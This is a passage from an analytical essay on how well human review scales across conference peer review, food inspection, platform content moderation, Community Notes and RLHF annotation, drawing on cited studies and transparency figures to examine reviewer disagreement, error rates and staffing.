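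Food inspections are more like moderation, because inspectors apply a detailed written code to many similar cases. In 2014 Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, began a randomised trial with the food-safety staff of King County, which includes Seattle. As Ho describes it, half the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections and scored violations independently. The team then used differences between their scores to find the rules that caused the most confusion, and trained inspectors on them.

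The joint visits were a duplicate-review study. Elias and Ho report that the inspectors cited major violations differently in 60% of inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the risks. That rate isn't comparable with the 23% at NeurIPS, because an inspection covers many possible violations, while a conference paper gets a single verdict. But the inspectors' disagreement does show that a detailed code and a shared employer don't guarantee consistent decisions.

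Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* compares later solo inspections by inspectors who had taken part in peer review with those by a control group. The participants detected more violations, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. The trial combined peer review with training, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Coordination took up inspection time, because on the shared day two people visited places that one could have inspected alone. If they worked five days a week, this used about a tenth of their inspection capacity for four months. A moderation team could run the same exercise in less time, because two people can judge the same post without travelling.

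Adding outside experts is harder. For *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) recruited 336 scientists over three years to comment on US patent applications. Examiners who received the comments searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant the patent in the first round. But the effects were weaker and the costs higher than earlier work had suggested.

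### Checklists and extra readers

Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the duplicate reviews from NeurIPS 2021 into separate claims. They estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually find. When one committee made a claim, the other made it only 34% of the time. About 18% of the checkable claims were contradicted by the paper under review, although a language model made that judgment and used the final version of each paper, which authors may have corrected after the review.

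Liu and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer the same checklist, with software filling in the answers. They measure a panel's error by how far its average score falls from the average that all qualified reviewers would give without help:

error = variance + bias²

Variance comes from which reviewers happen to be on the panel, while bias is a shift that the checklist causes in everyone's scores. The checklist helps only if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds. For panels of three simulated AI reviewers, it cut error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. In a test with 20 people, the error in their ranking of papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22. Both tests compare reviewers with other reviewers, so neither would detect a mistake that the whole field shares.

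Extra reviewers also help, but they add reviewing time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) fits a simulation to the NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, a paper that belongs between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews. Eight reviews raise this to 90%, but they also raise reviewing time from six hours per paper to 16. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) finds that slightly improving the quality of each review helps more than adding reviews, and that resubmitted borderline papers account for much of the workload.

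### Conference review in 2026

Both NeurIPS experiments took place before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then, AI has made both papers and reviews easier to write. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Submissions to ICLR 2027 seem likely to exceed 60,000.

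Conferences have kept recruiting reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that submissions to the AAAI conference roughly doubled to nearly 29,000 for 2026, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026), or just over four each, about the same as at NeurIPS in 2014. But the supply of reviewers is limited, and about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as one.

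Some conferences now restrict submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers and sets tighter limits for authors who have never published at a major venue. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors submitted more than 20 papers in the previous round. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule for new authors saved only about 4% of reviewing hours.

One proposed alternative is to have people who submit papers rank short summaries, and to give full reviews only to the finalists. In a simulation, this took a little over half as many hours and selected better papers. However, the simulation relies on an assumption about how accurately people can judge a summary, and no conference has measured that for this design.

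Checking for AI misuse adds work too. ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-written. It also used software to look for references to papers that don't exist. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked a flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

The best evidence on AI-assisted reviewing comes from ICML, a conference whose submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One rule banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The rules made almost no difference to scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the looser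 rule were 5.5% to 7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the looser rule, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported a use the rule didn't allow. An AI-text detector classified only 52% of reviews under the ban and 37% under the looser rule as human-written, although such detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the rules, not of AI-written reviews compared with purely human ones.

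Similar average scores also don't show that individual decisions are equally reliable. If reviewers rely on the same few models, their errors may become more alike. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI reviewers can disagree less than the human committees at NeurIPS did, especially when the models come from the same family. A duplicate-review experiment today might therefore find less disagreement than in 2021 even if reviewers were missing more flaws. To check for this, the organisers would have to include some papers with known flaws.

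## Content moderation as a record of review at scale

Social media companies have to hire their reviewers, whereas conferences can recruit them from among their authors. The largest platforms have paid thousands of people to check posts since about 2017, and EU law now requires the platforms to publish some of the results. Most of those posts came from people rather than AI systems, but the job is otherwise much like reviewing AI outputs, because moderators apply written rules to one item at a time and software selects many of the items they see.

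### How the workforce grew

In May 2017 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that 4,500 people reviewed reported content for the company and that it would add 3,000 within a year. Facebook reported 7,500 reviewers in July 2018 and about 15,000 in 2019, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Google promised in December 2017 that more than 10,000 of its people would work on content that might break its rules. TikTok's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff.

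These totals don't all cover the same kind of worker. Facebook also said it had 30,000 people working in "safety and security", but only about half of them reviewed content. Google's and TikTok's totals may include people who do other safety work.

Most of Facebook's moderators worked for outside firms such as Accenture and Cognizant. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* says this arrangement is easy to scale because the contractor runs the offices and manages the staff. But the platform doesn't choose the moderators or oversee their daily work, so it needs formal channels for passing on rules and discussing performance. The guide recommends that contractors at the platform's offices handle new policies, which change often, before the work moves to an outside site.

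Casey Newton described one such site in *The Trauma Floor*, a 2019 investigation for The Verge. Moderators at Cognizant's Phoenix office worked from Facebook's public rules, a longer internal version and a 15,000-word document called "Known Questions", which explained how to handle awkward cases. That document is much like the log of answered questions that Brooks recommended to software designers, and it has the same drawback that every moderator has to keep up with it.

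Language divides the work further. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report on their moderation, and these reports have included counts of moderators by language. In its first report, from late 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and one each for Dutch and Polish. A language's only moderator has no colleague in that language to share the queue or give a second reading.

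*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared moderator counts from six platforms with estimates of how much content users post in each language. Smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also had fewer moderators per unit of content than English. A platform's total headcount can therefore look adequate even when it has almost nobody to review content in some languages.

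### Items per day and audit scores

A moderator in Phoenix spent less than 30 seconds on each item and judged up to 400 a day, according to Newton. At that pace, the decisions would take at most three hours and 20 minutes of a shift.

Paul Barrett of New York University wrote in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) that Facebook's moderators reviewed about three million items a day. If 15,000 moderators each worked five days a week, each would have reviewed 280 items per working day. That is close to Newton's figure of about 1,500 decisions a week, or 300 a day.

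Each week Facebook picked 50 or 60 decisions by each moderator at Cognizant's Phoenix site for audit. Another Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook staff rechecked some of the auditor's verdicts. The target was 95% accuracy. A moderator who correctly removed a post but cited the wrong rule lost marks, so the score could understate how often users got the right outcome. It could also overstate this when the moderator and the auditor made the same mistake. One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as accurate.

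The samples were small, too. With 55 audited decisions, two errors give a score of 96.4% and three give 94.5%, which is below the target. If errors are independent, a moderator who is right 97% of the time would still miss the target in almost a quarter of weekly audits. Pooling several weeks would give a fairer score, but a supervisor would then take longer to notice that someone had misunderstood a new rule.

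Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. Barrett applied that rate to three million items a day and got 300,000 daily mistakes. A call was wrong if it departed from Facebook's own policy, and Zuckerberg attributed most mistakes to the difficulty of applying the policy's finer points.

### What Meta's precision figure measures

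In December 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta acknowledged that about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

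Precision, the share of removals that were correct, differs from both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. Even with a tenth of those removals wrong, it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted. The errors still affected many people. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta wrongly removed at least 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day.

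Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people take a sample of removed items and label whether each one violated the company's policies. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that these labellers make mistakes. The figure covers most but not all enforcement actions, and it combines the work of software and human reviewers. The similarity between this error rate and the one Zuckerberg admitted in 2018, both around one in ten, therefore doesn't show whether moderators have improved.

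A company can raise precision by removing only the clearest violations. In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its automated systems on serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, instead of using them to look for every kind. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the US had since fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today objects that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes, and points to a 20% fall in proactive action against bullying.

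The objection is sound for the number of mistakes, which can fall even if judgment doesn't improve. Judging the trade-off also requires the catch rate, the share of rule-breaking content that Meta catches, which its precision figure doesn't measure. Meta does publish prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. In its third-quarter report, prevalence held steady in most areas but rose for bullying on Facebook and for nudity and violent content on both platforms.

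Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which had altered how people labelled the samples. In the next quarter, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% for the same reasons, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). New instructions to labellers apparently raised the measured amount of rule-breaking by about half. A growing review team would face the same problem if it trained new people differently, because its error rate could change even if the posts and the reviewers' care stayed the same.

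None of these figures isolates the effect of staff size. Facebook more than tripled its reviewers between 2017 and 2019, years before it began publishing precision figures. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in Meta's report on the first half of that year. Worldwide precision did not fall sharply in that period, but Meta was also changing its software and enforcement priorities.

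Comparisons between languages may improve now that platforms report in a common format. They published their first DSA reports in this format in early 2026, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes. The format includes the number of moderators for each language and measures of automated accuracy for each service and language. But languages with few moderators also tend to have less training data for software, so a lower accuracy score wouldn't show that team size was the cause. A company could find out more by sending the same posts to large and small moderation sites, and repeating the test as the sites grew.

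### Why appeals produce higher error rates

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission. The platforms were judging their own decisions and, as with Anthropic's appeals, the rate covers only decisions that users contested. For example, if users appealed 5% of removals and won 30% of those appeals, the reversals would amount to 1.5% of all removals.

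People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved disputes, in a set of more than 1,800 cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also hears complaints about posts that a platform left up, which can expose missed violations.

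In the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes. According to Euronews (2026), it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, mostly because it found that platforms had failed to enforce their own rules. Someone had reported each of these posts and then pursued the complaint outside the platform, so the 70% is good evidence of serious failures among contested cases but a poor estimate of how often moderators misjudge hate speech.

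### Which posts people still judge

Software already makes most removals, but its share depends heavily on the rule. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives these figures for ordinary posts in the EU from January to June 2025, with percentages calculated from its counts:

| Type of violation | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
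| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All types | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%. People were still heavily involved in decisions that depend on context, such as whether a threat is a joke. These counts understate their work because they leave out every post that a moderator read and allowed.

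Users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of illegal content under the DSA in the same six months. Meta processed all of them manually, with a median time to action of 9.2 hours, but removed or restricted something in response to only about 19%. To keep decisions consistent, it applied the first manual decision to any duplicates. This also saves time, but it repeats any mistake in the first decision.

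The DSA also gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. They sent 401 notices that Meta could assign to Facebook, and 79% led to a removal. Another 339 notices led to no removal, and Meta couldn't tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault. Even if all 339 were about Facebook, 43% of trusted flaggers' notices would have led to a removal, more than twice the rate for ordinary users. A moderator who reads trusted flaggers' notices first will therefore find more violations per hour.

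### How Meta ranks items for review

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on whatever users reported. Meta says they spent too much of it on minor or harmless posts, and that many of their decisions did little to improve its software. It now ranks posts by how much harm they could do online or offline, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break its rules. The queue includes user reports and posts that software has flagged, and software can settle some reports without a person.

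Meta doesn't say how much weight each factor gets, but a simple example shows why the order of review matters. Suppose one post has an 80% chance of breaking a rule and will get 500 more views, while another has a 20% chance and will get 50,000. If the possible violations are equally severe, reviewing the first post prevents an expected 400 views of violating content, and reviewing the second prevents 10,000. The team should review the second post first, even though it probably doesn't break a rule. A team that sets priorities this way may find fewer violations per hour and still prevent more harm.

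The gain depends on how well the software estimates all three factors, since a post it wrongly rates as mild can wait behind thousands of others. Facebook's queue simulator showed that the best order can also change with staffing.

Ranking posts well for review weakens the case for hiring more moderators. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK regulator based partly on discussions with six platforms, notes that extra moderators would review progressively less harmful posts. They would still shorten the delay before review, during which a violating post often stays visible. A platform may decide that this benefit isn't worth the wages, so a backlog doesn't prove that it couldn't recruit more people.

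By 2025 Meta was also using language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was confident that they contained no violation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). This gives reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but they no longer see the violations that the models mistakenly clear.

### Replacing moderators with AI in 2025 and 2026

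In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors as it introduced more advanced AI over the next few years (Meta, 2026). By June AI was doing half of its content review, according to an Axios story cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a more limited plan than Hutchinson's headline suggests, in which AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said Meta wanted the savings to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

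If AI takes the easiest 90% of items and each remaining item takes ten times as long as an easy one, people still have 53% of the original work, so automating nine in ten tasks doesn't eliminate nine in ten jobs. Handling times for the remaining items may also vary more, which lengthens queues at the same utilisation.

TikTok has been cutting moderators too. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports layoffs of hundreds of TikTok and Meta workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies were also moving some of the work elsewhere, so job losses in one country don't show how many moderators AI has replaced. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described dismissed TikTok workers who were fighting the cuts.

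In test results published by Meta, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught, and a third helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. These gains are large, and the first result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and mistakes. But Meta chose which results to announce and did not give the sample sizes or underlying error rates.

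Meta also set the standard for its own systems. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. Experienced reviewers are a sensible benchmark, but a system that matched them perfectly would also repeat their misreadings of the policy.

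There is also some evidence from live use. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the new method. If the enforcement and measurement systems have similar blind spots, both will miss the same posts.

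AI could remove some coordination problems. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any of them as needed. Small language teams would no longer have to handle every surge alone. Companies could also apply the same rules to every queue at once, without months of training at separate sites.

Mistakes can spread just as fast. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. A Phoenix moderator who misread a rule could get at most about 1,500 decisions wrong in a week, while faulty software can affect every post it checks until someone notices. Meta keeps people in charge of policy, performance checks and the most serious cases, including final appeals over disabled accounts. Whether this is enough depends partly on how many of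 the software's routine decisions those people still check.

### Volunteer review in Community Notes

In X's Community Notes, volunteers rather than employees write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. TSPA warns that volunteers rarely make consistent decisions, because different groups take different approaches and may have no training. X deals with this by publishing a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

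X's published algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support. The rest is i_n, the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X generally shows a note once i_n reaches 0.40. This score measures agreement between opposing groups, which is harder to get than ordinary agreement but doesn't prove that a note is true.

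The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.76 million Community Notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10%. The published share of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. Some unpublished notes were wrong or unnecessary, so these figures don't measure how often the system fails. But many notes go unpublished because they don't attract enough ratings. One account, apparently automated, had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and only 3.1% were published.

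The institute found that the average time to publish a note fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few very slow notes can raise that average, so a typical published note probably appeared sooner. But even a note that appears after one day may be too late to reach most of a post's readers.

Meta introduced a similar programme in the US in 2025. By September its volunteers had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them. The company has since asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation, for advice on expanding the programme worldwide.

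X began allowing AI programs to write notes in July 2025, although human ratings still decide which ones appear. The change may get notes written sooner, but it also gives the same volunteers more to rate.

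## Annotation for AI training and evaluation

In a common annotation task, a person reads a user's request and two answers to it, then picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these preference labels to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Experts also write and check benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

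A moderator can compare a post with a written rule, but it is much harder to define what makes one AI output "better" than another. Annotation companies therefore spend a lot of time getting annotators to judge the same way.

### From guideline to finished label

A project usually starts with a written guideline. Applicants take a qualification test, and those who pass label a trial batch. In this calibration round, staff compare the results, discuss any disagreements and revise the guideline. Full labelling and audits follow.

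*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the work behind a dataset made by the chip company Nvidia. About 1,000 annotators, hired through the company Scale AI, scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores were more than two points apart.

Agreement was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness. The researchers and Scale AI then clarified awkward cases, such as how to rate an answer when the request itself is unclear. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. The team also kept only the three closest scores for each answer. After these changes, kappa was 0.706, and dropping the 10% of samples with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791.

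They and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations. If every annotation went through both reviews, each one they kept required on average about two labels and four reviews. A manager who budgeted only for three labels per answer would badly underestimate the work.

Training annotators also takes up a larger share of working time when more people split a job. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that HelpSteer2's annotators labelled 75 examples each on average, while the 189 annotators of a similar dataset, MultiPref, labelled 225 each. If training took two hours and each label took ten minutes, training would take up 14% of the working time of someone who labels 75 examples and 5% for someone who labels 225.

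*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's next dataset had more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It contains 40,476 pairs of answers with three retained labels each, or about 19 retained labels per annotator. With that many labels each, the same two hours of training would take up 39% of an annotator's time. Hiring more people can finish a dataset sooner, but the company has to train more people for the same number of labels.

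The larger project also needed specialists. Science annotators had degrees in relevant subjects, code annotators had worked as software engineers, and annotators for other languages were fluent in them. Scale AI supplied most of the workforce, and a second company, Translated, supplied the language specialists.

Scale AI's annotators usually rated one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, although the requests in other languages may also have been easier. If training was the cause, the same rating means different things in different parts of the dataset, and checking agreement within each company wouldn't reveal the difference.

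### How often annotators agree

These projects measure agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a large difference between two scores as worse than a small one. The version they use is

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

| Dataset | Annotators | What the figure covers | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
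| MultiPref | 189 | Preferences, before filtering | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | Preferences, before filtering | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | Helpfulness scores, after filtering | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | Preferences, after filtering | 0.890 |

MultiPref's 0.268 means that the squared difference between two people's ratings was only 27% smaller than chance would produce. The two HelpSteer2 figures come from the same annotation project. The lower one includes the samples with large disagreements and measures the gap between two helpfulness scores, which is noisier than either score alone.

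The table doesn't show that larger teams agree more, because filtering can create agreement. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three most similar labels produces perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller in Nvidia's data because its annotators weren't guessing and many samples had only three labels to begin with. Still, the kappa of 0.890 measures agreement among the labels Nvidia kept, and is weak evidence of how consistently 6,400 people judged the answers.

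Training doesn't remove all disagreement. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of answers to a group of highly educated internal annotators who had been through several rounds of training, and to a group hired from the general public. The groups reached the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other had a preference, so most of their disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth reporting.

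The paper also reports that an AI annotator matched the trained group 64% of the time, and presents this as worse than the 70% for people. But the AI was compared on 85 examples chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them, and it matched the untrained group on only 44% of these. The AI therefore seems to have been closer to the trained annotators than to the untrained ones on hard cases, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was worse than untrained people overall.

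Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" labels to test models.

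Ten people are a small sample, but the result helps to interpret disagreement between annotators. If a person has a settled preference but reports it correctly only 80% of the time, they will give the same answer twice in 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), leaving ties aside. Two people with the same preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of about 70% therefore doesn't prove that annotators want different things.

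### Mistakes, tastes and unsettled opinions

Researchers disagree about whether annotators' judgments differ more often because of error or because people want different answers. If the cause is mostly error, a company should train annotators better and remove the outliers. If people want different answers, removing the outliers also removes the views of some users.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between annotators comes from differences in taste or unclear requests. Annotators preferred different answers, and at least one of them felt strongly, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by cause. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, unclear requests in about a fifth of both, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. These percentages overlap because a case can have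 several causes.

The evidence that taste matters is convincing, since one person may want a short answer about necklaces and another a long one. The exact percentages are less certain. Three of the researchers classified 50 cases from each dataset and agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also inferred the causes from the answers, and someone who prefers the longer answer may not have noticed a mistake in it.

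For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 questions about local life. Three people judged three answers to each question and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. A reward model trained to find a single winner would discard the other accepted answers. For example, "1957" and "1963" are both reasonable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

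However, the 79% is weaker evidence of real differences in outlook than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority approved. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of those differences.

A third possibility is that many annotators have no settled opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36.7% in the PluriHarms dataset. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

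The 56.4% probably overstates the problem. Across all PRISM annotators, only 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%, were inconsistent. The two figures can differ this much if most annotators had only a few similar pairs and a few had many. Annotators also scored several models' answers side by side, so a greeting's score could depend on the answers next to it.

In PluriHarms, some of the "similar" requests differed in how harmful they were, so their scores should have differed too. A fairer test of consistency uses only the pairs that meant the same thing. People's scores were within 15 points of each other for 71% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart for 17%, which is still a lot of inconsistency for judgments about harm.

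This inconsistency doesn't average out. The less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. They don't know whether models trained on the remaining labels would be better. Inconsistent annotators could also be more tolerant for reasons unrelated to their inconsistency.

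Agreement between annotators also depends on the items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several AI models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Non-experts showed a similar drop. The researchers point to unclear wording and rules that are hard to apply. Different tastes alone wouldn't explain why people and AI models have trouble with the same texts. A company could use disagreement between AI models to decide which items need a second human reader, although this would miss items on which all the models make the same mistake.

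More specific questions can also help raters agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbot replies to people in distress. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the person and 0.69 for how much it offered a new way to see the problem. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.39 to 0.85. Narrow questions also leave someone else to decide how much a good reply should soothe.

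### What hiring more annotators can fix

Extra annotators help most when disagreement comes from random mistakes, which a majority vote can correct, as in the earlier example of triple labelling. More votes don't settle a difference in taste. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will favour short answers 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the result more predictable, but just as many users still dislike it. Knowing the size of the split is more useful, and estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 90 people. They also have to resemble the users, so 90 varied people will give a better estimate than 1,000 similar ones.

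Developers can then keep all the votes instead of only the winning answer. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favoured one answer even where people were divided. They trained a model to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, and it was better at recognising divisive pairs of answers. Hiring annotators doesn't settle what the chatbot should do with a divisive request, for instance ask the user what they want, so someone still has to set a policy.

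If annotators have no settled opinion about an item, another person's label adds little, and the company should ask a clearer question or drop the item. To find out whether this is why annotators disagree, the company can show them some of the same pairs again a week later. If they agree with themselves 95% of the time but with one another only 70% of the time, they probably have different tastes or read the guideline differently. If both figures are about 70%, their judgments are unstable. Repeated items take time away from new ones, but a few hundred would be enough to choose between very different remedies.

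### Annotation companies under strain

Scale AI is a rare case of a chief executive blaming coordination problems at his own company. In July 2025 it laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo that CNBC and others reported, the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, wrote that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and created too many layers and too much bureaucracy. He planned to merge its 16 teams into five.

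Coordination problems probably weren't the only cause. Meta had just bought 49% of Scale AI, and some of Meta's competitors were reportedly taking their work elsewhere. Losing those customers would have given Scale AI a reason to cut staff even if its managers worked together well. The memo also mentioned changes in demand.

Scale AI also had trouble with quality control. In June 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about a programme in which experts were supposed to help train Google's chatbot. According to the documents, which covered March 2023 to April 2024, unqualified people had got into the programme and submitted gibberish, wrong information and AI-written text. Scale AI disputed the report and said it had removed spam before sending work to customers. If so, the customer didn't receive bad data, but the company still had to pay people to find it.

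xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, took a different approach to expertise. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that it had dismissed about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team. Most were generalist "AI tutors", and the company said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. As models improve, fewer generalists can spot their mistakes in fields such as medicine, so the change makes sense. But specialists can't easily cover for one another, which brings back the problem of many small queues.

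The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one worker at GlobalLogic, which supplied people to rate Google's AI answers, had seen the time limit for a task fall from 30 minutes to 15. Raters who disagreed sometimes had to meet and reach a consensus, and one said that the more forceful person would push the other into changing their answer. Google said that these ratings were one of many sources of feedback and didn't directly affect its models.

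Such meetings take two people's time and, as in conference review, can make agreement figures misleading. A company would learn more by saving both verdicts before the meeting and then checking how often the discussion led to the right answer.

### When annotators use AI

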